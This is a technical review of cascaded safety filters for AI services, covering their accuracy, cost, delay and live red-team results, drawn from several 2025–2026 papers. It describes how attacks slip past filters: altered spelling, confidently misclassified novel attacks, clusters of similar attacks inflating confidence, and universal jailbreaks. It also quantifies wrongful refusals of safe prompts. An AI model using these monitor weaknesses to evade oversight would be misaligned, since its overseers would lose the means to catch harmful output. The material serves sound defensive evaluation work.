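| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 49 ms | 0.412 | 49 ms | 0.948 | 66 ms |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 24 ms | 0.981 | 24 ms | 0.927 | 24 ms |
| Rules and LightGBM | 0.909 | 32 ms | 0.435 | 37 ms | 0.942 | 38 ms |
| Rules, LightGBM and Mamba | 0.911 | 33 ms | 0.573 | 43 ms | 0.942 | 39 ms |

On every test, the full pipeline's F1 is no higher than that of the better of its two classifiers. The reasons differ between familiar and held-out data.

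On familiar data, the pattern rules probably caused the drop to 0.911, although Majhi and colleagues don't explain it. The rules settled 1,051 of the 5,924 test prompts, and no later layer could reverse those decisions. In an appendix, a cascade of LightGBM and Mamba, apparently without the rules, scored 0.9705 on the same test. The results on corrupted text also fit this explanation, because altered spelling keeps many patterns from matching. The rules settled only about 4.5% of those prompts, and F1 was only 0.006 lower than with LightGBM alone.

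As a rough estimate from the published figures, the pipeline's F1 of 0.909 implies about 600 errors, compared with 199 for LightGBM alone. If the rules only blocked prompts and the pipeline missed as many attacks as LightGBM alone, the roughly 400 extra errors were acceptable prompts that the rules blocked. Nearly 40% of the rules' blocks would then have been wrong, and the pipeline's false positive rate would have been about 17%, compared with 2.5% for LightGBM. Adding Mamba could hardly help because it received only 1.9% of the prompts.

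Rules at the front worked much better for personal information. The pipeline matched the F1 of LightGBM alone, 0.990, and cut the average delay from 53 ms to 2.9 ms. The rules must have handled nearly all of these prompts, since strings such as card numbers have a recognizable form.

On held-out data, the main problem was LightGBM's confident errors, described earlier. The pipeline sent Mamba only the 20% of prompts that LightGBM scored as uncertain. The pipeline's recall was 40%, compared with 97.5% for Mamba alone, though Mamba may have been trained on the sources of the held-out data.

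### Widening the escalation range

A wider margin sends Mamba more of the prompts that LightGBM gets wrong. Increasing the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 widened the range of escalated scores from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65. On held-out data, this raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 and average delay from 39 to 43 ms. On familiar and corrupted data, F1 changed by no more than 0.002. A team that tests only on familiar data could therefore conclude that a narrow margin is sufficient.

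Majhi and colleagues tried wider margins in a separate experiment on corrupted text. That experiment used the version of LightGBM that did poorly on such text, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table above.

| Margin | Escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.346 |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 0.429 |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 0.514 |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 0.645 |

With the widest margin, LightGBM decided only prompts that scored below 0.15 or above 0.85. The cascade still scored far below the 0.927 that Mamba achieves alone on corrupted text, because many of the prompts LightGBM got wrong had scores that extreme and so weren't escalated. Widening the margin can catch errors LightGBM is unsure about while escalating a reasonable number of prompts, but catching its very confident errors requires escalating almost everything.

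The margin also has to suit the classifier's decision threshold. In toxic comment detection, where LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, a margin of 0.15 covers scores from 0 to 0.30. Most harmless comments score in that range, and the pipeline escalated 99.5% of all comments, so it ran both classifiers on nearly every input.

### What the pipeline costs

Majhi and colleagues estimate costs from the delay per prompt and the hourly price of a rented server:

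cost per million prompts = hourly price × delay in milliseconds / 3.6

| Detector | Delay | Estimated cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |
| WildGuard 7B | 418 ms | $140.78 |

The prices are Amazon's list prices from December 2025, $0.202 an hour for the server without a GPU and $1.006 an hour for the smaller of the two GPU servers. The researchers measured the delays on more powerful machines, not on the servers they priced. They also processed one prompt at a time, while a busy service would process many together and get more work from each GPU. The ratios between detectors are therefore only a rough guide.

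For held-out data, the paper reports a pipeline cost of $3.58 per million prompts, about half the cost of Mamba alone. This leaves out the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts it escalates. Including it gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80, or about $4.15, so the saving is closer to 40%. On familiar data, where the rules settle 18% of the prompts and Mamba receives 1.9%, the same calculation gives about $2.40.

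The pipeline reduces GPU use but not delay. It takes 33 ms on familiar data, compared with 24 ms for Mamba alone, because LightGBM is the slower of the two classifiers. The pipeline can still be worthwhile if GPUs are scarce, but a service that already has one would get faster answers by sending everything to Mamba, and would also catch far more of the attacks in held-out data.

Replacing LightGBM with the SVM could reduce cost and delay. The paper describes such a variant but reports no pipeline results for it. On familiar data, the SVM is nearly as accurate as LightGBM and escalates less than 8% of prompts when the range of escalated scores is 0.3 wide. The SVM takes 3.4 ms, so the average delay would be at most about 3.4 + 0.08 × 24.3, or 5.3 ms, and the cost would be around $0.70 per million prompts. But the SVM is no better than LightGBM at recognizing unfamiliar attacks, so this variant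 would probably miss many of them too.

### Choosing the thresholds together

Database researchers have studied cascade thresholds in more detail for semantic filtering, the task of selecting documents that meet a condition stated in plain language, such as "this review complains about billing". A small model decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a large language model, called the oracle, whose answers are treated as correct.

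*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses three layers. A small model first checks only the most relevant passages of a document. If it isn't confident enough, it checks the whole document, and if it still isn't, GPT-5.5 decides. Each of the first two layers has a single confidence threshold, which applies to both yes and no answers.

In one of their examples, the three layers cost 1, 3 and 20 units per document. A document gets a confidence of 0.85 from the first layer and 0.90 from the second. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, the first layer decides, at a cost of 1. Raising the first threshold to 0.90 sends the document to the second layer and brings the cost to 4. If the second threshold is also raised, to 0.95, the oracle decides, and the total is 24. Over a whole collection,

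cost = Σ (c₁ + D₁c₂ + D₁D₂c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of checking a document at each layer, and D₁ and D₂ equal 1 if the first and second layers would escalate it and 0 otherwise.

A stricter first-layer threshold always takes at least as much computation, but it doesn't always reduce errors. He et al. prove the second point with two documents that get first-layer confidences of 0.3 and 0.7. The first layer classifies only the 0.3 document correctly, and the second layer classifies only the 0.7 document correctly. The second layer is confident enough to decide every document it receives.

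| First threshold | Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First layer decides both | 1 |
| 0.5 | Second layer decides the 0.3 document, first layer decides the 0.7 document | 2 |
| 0.8 | Second layer decides both | 1 |

A team that tunes one layer at a time can miss such effects. He and colleagues instead compare pairs of thresholds:

1. They run the small model on the documents and store its answers and confidences, so that trying new thresholds doesn't require running it again.
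2. They list up to 32 values for the first threshold and 64 for the second, which makes at most 2,048 pairs, and calculate what each pair would cost.
3. They have the oracle label a random sample of documents, between 119 and 3,618 in their experiments.
4. For each first threshold, they test the second thresholds from strictest to loosest. The test checks whether the whole cascade agrees with the oracle often enough, and they stop at the first failure.
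5. They use the cheapest pair that passed. If none passed, the oracle decides every document.

With a 90% agreement target, the method should fall below the target in at most 5% of runs. Choosing the layers' thresholds jointly gave an average accuracy of 93.8% over 13 tasks. Tuning the layers one at a time gave 90.6% and cost 2.65 times as much.

He et al. state that nobody has audited their cost figures and that the one-at-a-time procedure needs a separate check. Agreement also fell below the target in 6 of 20 runs on one task, far more often than the method should allow. There are sound reasons to consider the layers together, but how much this saves remains uncertain.

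### Separate thresholds for yes and no

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, tested four semantic-filtering systems on ten tasks. To find out whether a cascade that calls the oracle too often has a poor small model or poor thresholds, they calculated the largest share of documents that each small model could have decided while the cascade still met its accuracy target. This calculation requires the oracle's answer for every document, so it works for diagnosing a cascade afterward but not for setting thresholds in use.

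Two of the systems, LOTUS and BARGAIN, use the same small model and had almost identical potential on every task. At a target of 95% accuracy, LOTUS avoided 83% of oracle calls on average and BARGAIN avoided 49%. LOTUS met the target in 98.2% of runs and BARGAIN in 98.8%, so BARGAIN's extra oracle calls improved reliability only slightly overall. They made a larger difference on a set of long legal contracts, where LOTUS missed the target in 13 of 100 runs and BARGAIN in none.

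The gap is probably due in part to BARGAIN's two thresholds having to be equally far from 0.5, while LOTUS could set each one separately. BARGAIN also tests its thresholds more cautiously, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. Still, a small model is often more reliable on one answer, "yes" or "no", than on the other, and symmetric thresholds can't take advantage of this. GuardChain has the same limitation, but Google DeepMind's cascade doesn't.

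A method for setting thresholds may also work well with one detector and badly with another. Hou and colleagues took the small model from a third system, ScaleDoc, and set its thresholds with the LOTUS and BARGAIN methods. With its own method, ScaleDoc avoided 51% of oracle calls and met the target in 85% of runs. With the LOTUS method, it avoided about as many calls and met the target in 96% of runs. With the BARGAIN method, it met the target in 99% of runs but avoided only 21% of calls.

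### Learning which inputs to escalate

A fixed escalation range depends only on the first layer's score. A learned router is another small model that uses the score and other features to predict whether an input is worth escalating. According to Majhi and colleagues, SafeRoute, a 2025 system, trains such a router to send hard prompts to a larger guard model and easier ones to a smaller one.

Majhi and colleagues also built a router of their own. It is a set of 200 decision trees that uses LightGBM's score and five simple features of the text, such as its length and how often words repeat. They chose the router's threshold to maximize

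accuracy − 0.05 × escalation rate

so escalating another 20% of prompts has to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point. On familiar data, the router escalated 1.1% of prompts and the cascade had an F1 of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed margin of 0.10. The paper says the router cut escalations to about a fifth. That is hard to reconcile with the main pipeline, which escalated only 1.9% of familiar prompts with a wider margin, although its rules had already settled many of them.

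On corrupted text, the router did worse than the fixed margin, with an F1 of 0.31 against 0.39. It escalated only 0.4% of the prompts because it had been trained only on uncorrupted text, where LightGBM's confident scores were usually right. A learned router can thus fail under the same distribution shift as the classifier it is supposed to correct. Majhi and colleagues suggest also training the router on corrupted examples.

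A router can also compare an input with others like it. In *CascadeFilter*, the confidence score rises when the small model gives the same answer to documents with similar embeddings, and falls when it gives different answers. Without this adjustment, average accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% and cost more than doubled. The adjustment is a weakness in safety screening if the small model wrongly allows a whole group of similar attacks, because its consistent answers will raise the confidence score for each of those errors.

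### From sorting documents to screening for harm

The cost formula applies unchanged to an input filter, as does the advice to evaluate combinations of thresholds on the whole cascade. Setup costs matter less for a filter, though. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, a system called Task Cascade cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as sending every document to the oracle, largely because it designs a new cascade for each question. A filter can use the same cascade for millions of messages, which spreads the setup cost over all of them.

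The accuracy target doesn't transfer, because accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare. In the million-message example, a cascade that allowed everything would easily pass a 95% target, and it would also be the cheapest option because it would never use the judge. The problem also appears when positives are much less rare. When Hou and colleagues made 10% of the documents positive, the systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 percentage points, although all of them had the same accuracy target. With 90% positive, the difference was below 3 points.

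An input filter therefore needs separate limits on misses and false alarms. A team could choose the thresholds with the lowest running cost that keep recall above, say, 90% and the false positive rate below 0.1%. The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure because acceptable messages are plentiful, but recall is much harder because harmful ones are rare. Even if the cascade catches every harmful example in a test, the team needs 29 of them to be 95% confident that recall is above 90%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 290,000 messages to include that many. At that rate, the largest sample in the *CascadeFilter* experiments, 3,618 documents, would probably contain none.

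Teams usually get around this by using collections of known attacks, but, as described earlier, recall may be much lower on new attacks.

The statistical guarantees also assume a fixed collection of documents. Hou and colleagues point out that thresholds set for one collection may stop working once new documents arrive, and suggest watching for changes in the small model's scores, which requires no new labels. A filter's traffic changes constantly, partly because some users try to get past it. Watching the scores could reveal a broad change, such as many users writing in a new language, but would probably not reveal 100 new attacks among a million messages, especially if the first layer gave them the same low scores as ordinary questions.

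## What does a cascade save in money and time?

A cascade can reduce average cost and delay, but inputs that reach the last layer wait slightly longer than they would without one. When the last layer is a low-priced LLM judge, the savings on computing can be smaller than the cost of wrongly refusing acceptable messages.

### The cost of an average input

If layer i costs cᵢ per input and has an escalation rate of eᵢ, the three-layer cost formula from the previous section becomes, on average,

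C = c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₁e₂c₃

Suppose the layers cost $3, $30 and $1,000 per million inputs, and the first two each escalate 10% of what they receive. The cascade then costs 3 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $16 per million. More than 60% of that is spent on the 1% of inputs that reach the last layer.

A two-layer cascade is cheaper than its second layer alone if c₁ + e₁c₂ < c₂, which means

e₁ < 1 − c₁/c₂

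A first layer that costs a tenth as much as the second therefore saves money if it escalates less than 90% of inputs. Most cascades escalate well below their break-even rate, but GuardChain did not on toxic comments. At the estimated prices given earlier for LightGBM and Mamba, it had to escalate less than about 59% of comments to save money, and it escalated 99.5%.

The size of the saving depends on the same two numbers. A two-layer cascade costs less than its second layer alone by a factor of

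c₂/C = 1 / (c₁/c₂ + e₁)

If the first layer costs a third as much as the second, a cascade can cut costs by at most a factor of 3, even if the first layer escalates nothing. If the first layer is free but escalates 10% of inputs, the limit is a factor of 10. These figures assume that escalated inputs cost the same to check as others. If they tend to be longer, c₂ has to be the average cost of checking the escalated inputs.

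### A check against Anthropic's figures

Cunningham and colleagues published enough detail about Anthropic's cascades to test the formula. In the first version, the first layer costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second layer costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.100 = 0.433 units. The first layer accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that cost, the same share they report.

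The total saving is harder to reproduce. The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier it replaced, but the updated second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 1/0.433, or 2.3. The published inputs are approximate, so rounding may explain part of the gap. The figures would also agree if the new classifier had saved a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.

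The formula is more accurate for the next version, in which a linear probe that adds almost no cost escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The cost should fall from 0.433 to about 0.055 units, a factor of 7.9, and the paper reports a factor of roughly 8.

A similar pair of detectors did even better on stored test data, using 100 times less computation than the external classifier alone. Since the probe uses almost no computation, that implies an escalation rate of about 1%. At the live rate of 5.5%, the pair would use only 18 times less computation, so a saving measured on test data may not hold for real traffic.

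An earlier Anthropic filter increased the computation needed to serve the model by 23%. The newest system needs 3.5% as much computation as the last-generation filter it was compared with. If that filter also added about 23%, the newest system adds less than 1%.

### What an LLM judge costs

*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to screen messages that people embed in Ethereum blockchain transactions. The researchers sent the same 1,000-byte message, about 340 tokens for most models, to seven language models over the internet. The table converts each model's price to a price per million messages.

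| Model | Average delay | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9 s | $35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.5 s | $207 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 s | $690 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 1.2 s | $715 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 s | $863 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3 s | $1,320 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 s | $4,450 |

The most expensive model cost 128 times as much as the cheapest, and price predicted speed poorly. These figures cover only cost and delay, not accuracy, and the cheapest model might not be accurate enough.

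Prices have fallen quickly since then. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model in that series, to $0.20 per million input tokens from July 30, 2026 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*), a drop of roughly 80% according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI now lists the newer GPT-6 Luna at $0.10. If GPT-6 Luna splits the test message into about as many tokens as GPT-4.1 did, a million such messages would cost about $35, a twentieth of the GPT-4.1 price.

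A judge also has to process the policy, which can be much longer than the message. The next table shows the cost at OpenAI's list prices for a 2,000-token policy, a 100-token message and a 10-token verdict. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of text that many requests start with and charges a tenth of the usual price to reuse it. The policy has to come before the message to be cached this way.

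| Cost per million messages | No caching | Cached policy | Cached policy, 300 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $215 | $35 | $185 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4,300 | $700 | $3,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $21,500 | $3,500 | $18,500 |

Suppose a first layer costs $2.77 per million messages, as GuardChain's LightGBM does, and escalates 5% to a judge with a cached policy and no reasoning. The cascade saves about $30 per million messages with Luna and $660 with Sol. At a million messages a day, that is about $11,000 a year with Luna and $240,000 with Sol. The Luna saving may not cover the cost of building and maintaining another layer.

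Uber considered this trade-off for the assistants it offers customers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge on every message with a hybrid that uses embeddings for clear cases and the judge for the rest. It rates both "high" on accuracy, but the hybrid required Uber to maintain both the judge and a set of stored examples for every assistant. Uber chose the judge alone. The paper gives only ratings for this comparison, so the size of any difference in accuracy is unknown.

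### Average delay and the slowest requests

When layers run one after another, the average delay follows the same formula as the cost. Suppose the first layer takes 5 ms and escalates 5% of messages to a judge that takes 800 ms. The average delay is 5 + 0.05 × 800, or 45 ms, but 95% of messages take 5 ms and the rest take 805 ms, which is 5 ms longer than if they had gone straight to the judge.

Engineers therefore often set limits on percentiles. The 90th percentile, or P90, is the delay that 90% of requests don't exceed, and Uber requires it to be below 100 ms. The example cascade meets this limit with a P90 of 5 ms. If it escalated 11% of messages, the average delay would still be 93 ms, but the P90 would rise to 805 ms. With a judge this slow, a P90 limit caps escalation at about 10%, and a limit on the 99th percentile caps it at about 1%.

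Some users also face long waits more often than others. If escalations were independent, a ten-message conversation would have a 40% chance of at least one. But a nurse who asks about drug doses would trigger them much more often, because her ordinary questions resemble harmful ones.

Delays also vary within a layer. Ahmed and colleagues' embedding filter has a median delay of 41 ms, and its 99th-percentile delay, given earlier, is about eight times as long.

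The choice of judge has a large effect on the longest waits. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a judge that generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading before it decides. It reports 0.664 seconds per prompt for this judge, against 0.067 for one without reasoning on the same type of GPU. It also cites work by Sreedhar and colleagues in which unrestricted reasoning increased the delay by 171%, compared with 35% for reasoning limited to one sentence. Another option is to generate the verdict before the explanation, as XGuard does. *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 ms to a text verdict with this method.

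Network delay also matters. Pal and colleagues found that models reached through outside APIs couldn't consistently meet Uber's limit, so they ran open-weight models on the company's own servers. The model they chose has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Its median delay in their tests was 95 ms, compared with 170 ms for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model took 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of acceptable messages.

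### Ways to hide the delay

Starting both layers in the example at once would cut the longest wait only from 805 to 800 ms, and the judge would start on every message, which would lose most of the saving. Running checks in parallel makes more sense when the detectors take about the same time and look for different things. Three 50 ms checks, one each for personal data, injection and off-purpose requests, take 50 ms in parallel instead of 150 ms in sequence.

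The model can start its reply while the filter is still checking the message, and the software can hold the text back until the verdict arrives. If the model needs 500 ms to produce its first words, a user whose message is escalated waits 805 ms for them instead of 1,305 ms. The service wastes some computation on replies to blocked messages, but not much when blocks are rare. Starting early is riskier for an agent, which could send an email or make a payment before the verdict. Uber requires the input check to finish before its agents act. A compromise is to let the model draft text early but hold every tool call until the filter has approved the message.

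Many services show a reply as the model generates it, and a detector can check the text during generation. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the detector's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the detector finishes before the next token is due and adds no delay.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its detector takes 23.7 ms to check the next token of 64 replies at once. The paper also gives this as 0.37 ms per token per reply, which helps estimate cost, but the delay for each reply is still the full 23.7 ms. The detector would keep up with a model that takes 30 ms per token, but not one that takes 19 ms.

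In tests of another streaming detector, *ADTGuard* (2026), the model took about 19 ms to generate each token. The detector raised the time to the first token from 104 to 127 ms for a 1,000-token prompt. It raised the time for a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or about 12%.

Even a detector that reads the model's own activations can add delay if the server has to wait for it. *PGuard* (2026) found that most of its overhead came from processing the prompt one token at a time. It reduced this overhead by processing chunks in parallel and calculating risk scores only where the system reports them. A streaming check, however fast, may stop a harmful reply only after the user has read part of it.

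Caching the judge's policy shouldn't change any verdict, because the judge still checks each message in full. Caching verdicts saves more but is riskier. Because the right verdict can depend on context, the software should reuse one only when the message, earlier conversation, system prompt and policy version all match. If it also reuses verdicts for messages with similar embeddings, it can approve a harmful request because the judge approved a harmless one on the same subject.

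Xiong and colleagues use a strict form of stored verdict. The sender has a message checked in advance, and the checking service signs the exact text it approved. Verifying the signature took 67 microseconds for a 100-byte message, while an LLM check at that point took 1.1 seconds. The sender still has to wait for the original check.

### Checking the reply instead of the input

A service can also drop the input filter and check only the model's replies. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter on 1,250 prompts written by trained annotators, about half of them harmful. "Useful" means that the user received a safe reply relevant to the prompt, which can be a refusal with an explanation. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of the 632 safe prompts that ended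 in a block.

| Filter position | Useful replies | Harmful replies shown | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Input only | 47.8% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Reply only | 85.7% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Input and reply | 45.8% | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| Reply only, flagged replies rewritten | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0% |

The input filter looks much worse than it is because the study counts a standard block notice as useless and the model's own tailored refusal as useful. The filter blocked 622 prompts, 581 of them harmful. For an operator who is content to block harmful prompts, the last two columns are more informative. They show that the input filter exposes users to fewer harmful replies but refuses more safe prompts.

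A two-day replay of 150,454 live inputs suggests that the difference is small in ordinary traffic. Removing the input filter and keeping the reply filter would have cut wrongful blocks from about 178 to 140 and raised the number of harmful replies shown from about 118 to 120. An automatic grader assigned the harm labels and nobody checked them by hand, so the increase of two harmful replies is very uncertain.

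Checking only replies has drawbacks that this comparison leaves out. The service pays to generate a reply to every message, and it has to delay the text or risk withdrawing it after the user has read it. An agent may also act before the check. The study doesn't measure the full delay for users. It reports average times of 1.07 to 2.22 seconds for calls to the Azure filter, mostly due to the network, and about 0.01 seconds for a local classifier. The local figure is an average over batches of 32, so a single message could take considerably longer.

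Rewriting a flagged reply took 0.467 seconds on average. Since 9.6% of replies were flagged, this adds 0.045 seconds per message when averaged over all messages. The system used probes to identify the subject and to choose between a rewrite and a refusal. When language models did this instead, the average time per flagged reply rose to 13.8 seconds, with similar outcomes. The rewrites recovered nearly all the blocked replies, but Hu and colleagues found that some on subjects close to self-harm had lost information about where to get help.

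### What false alarms cost

To compare filters fully, an operator has to add the cost of errors to the cost of computing:

total cost per input = C + (1 − π)fk + π(1 − r)m

As before, π, f and r are the base rate, false positive rate and recall. Refusing an acceptable message costs k on average, including the cost of support requests, appeals and users who leave. Missing a harmful message costs m on average.

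In the million-message example, the single-layer filter refused 9,999 acceptable messages. If each refusal costs the operator 10 cents, the total is about $1,000, far more than the $35 for a Luna judge with a cached policy. The two-layer cascade refused about 200 acceptable messages, which would cost $20. But it missed 9.5 more harmful messages on average, so the $980 saving is worthwhile only if each extra miss costs less than about $103. For requests that could lead to serious injury, a provider would set m much higher and choose thresholds that favor recall.

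The value of k is hard to find in published work. Hu and colleagues count wrongful blocks but don't report whether the affected users complained, tried again or left. An operator can estimate k from its own records by comparing users who had a message blocked with similar users who didn't.

Human review is easier to price. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers paid about £9 an hour labeled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents per comment. At 8.3 cents per message, reviewing all 10,094 messages that the single-layer filter flagged would cost about $840, while reviewing the roughly 286 that the cascade flags would cost about $24. The cascade's largest saving may therefore be in human labor. Specialists or lengthy appeals would cost more. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) also finds that every model tested on videos was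 much cheaper than human reviewers.

Human review can still be worth its cost as a last layer for uncertain cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) bases the decision to escalate on the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. If the reviewer is always right, a review pays for itself when the chance that the judge's verdict is wrong exceeds this ratio. If a review costs 8.3 cents and a mistake costs $2, the operator should send a message to a person whenever that chance is above about 4%. Like any escalation rule based on confidence, this works only if the judge is well calibrated.

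## How have cascades performed on live services?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from cascades running on their chat models. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's newest design flagged one query in 2,000 for refusal and used far less computation than its predecessors. The evidence that it also stops more attacks is much weaker. OpenAI has published less about refusals in everyday use, but an outside test suggests that its stronger safeguards also block more legitimate biology requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives no error rates from Google's live use of probes.

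### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's first version, Constitutional Classifiers (2025), used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. The company wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain tightly controlled chemicals. The company then generated the classifiers' training examples from these rules.

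Anthropic reports that its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to try to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden questions.

Checking questions and answers separately can miss harm that is recognizable only when the two are read together. "Yes, double the amount" is harmless after a question about pancake batter but not after one about a dangerous dose, and a classifier that receives only the reply can't tell these cases apart. A question can also seem acceptable until the model begins to answer it.

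Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the user's message first, then scores the reply in small batches as the model generates it, with the message included each time. This took 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model had to process the replies. To reduce the compute, the team built two cascades. The first runs a small language model before a larger one, and the second runs a probe first.

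Anthropic tested each system by paying red-teamers, people who try to defeat a safeguard so that its developers can fix it. They had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on at least six. An answer qualified only if automated graders judged it at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

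| System | Relative cost | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

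The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts and do not appear in the paper. The calculation assumes that each attempt had the same small chance of success.

### Training a probe to wait for the harmful part

A reply can turn harmful halfway through, but each label in the training data covers a whole exchange. If training weights every token equally, a harmful label also raises the probe's scores for the harmless opening. The probe then tends to flag acceptable exchanges that begin the same way.

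Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They first smoothed the probe's raw scores by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, so a single odd word doesn't trigger a flag. In use, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

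The other change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each position in the text counts in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed score:

loss = Σ wₜ × errorₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

If an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the two low scores hardly affect the loss, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless. When the exchange is acceptable, the score of 3 is a false alarm and accounts for nearly all of the loss. This suits a filter that stops a reply at the first flag, since one false alarm is enough to spoil an acceptable answer.

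The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining the two reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer of the protected model, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. The probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

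However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though the team had set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Two filters with equal refusal rates on general traffic can therefore refuse harmless scientific requests at quite different rates.

### Combining the two scores

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange while the model is generating its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In most of the cascades described earlier, the last layer's verdict simply replaces the earlier one. Here the final score combines both:

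final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 2 and the threshold for refusal is 0. A classifier score of −4 makes the final score −0.7, and the exchange continues. A classifier score of 1 makes it 1.55, and the system refuses.

Keeping the probe's score is useful because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. They ranked the red-team exchanges less similarly than two separate language-model classifiers did. In the tests, combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two language-model classifiers. The team chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

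### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

The refusal rate for the probe cascade comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter processes real traffic but its decisions don't affect users. The deployment ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the final check cleared about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges.

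Anthropic's summary gives the result as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of queries. Relative to that rate, the drop is about 32%, so most of the improvement came before the cascade.

At the published rates, the probe cascade would refuse 500 of every million queries, compared with 360 for the two-model cascade it improves on. That increase may be acceptable given that the probe cascade uses an eighth of the computation. Part of the gap could come from differences in traffic, since the two systems protected different models at different times.

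Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure counts all refused queries, some of which were presumably harmful. Wrongful refusals therefore can't exceed 0.05% of traffic and are probably rarer. For example, if one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused every one, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

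The probe cascade has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single success. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts and includes the measured rates of all the other systems. If the probe cascade and the old separate classifiers were equally easy to break, a result at least this favorable to the probe cascade would occur about 15% of the time.

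The evidence for checking questions and answers together is somewhat better. The three systems that do this had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% or 5% of the time.

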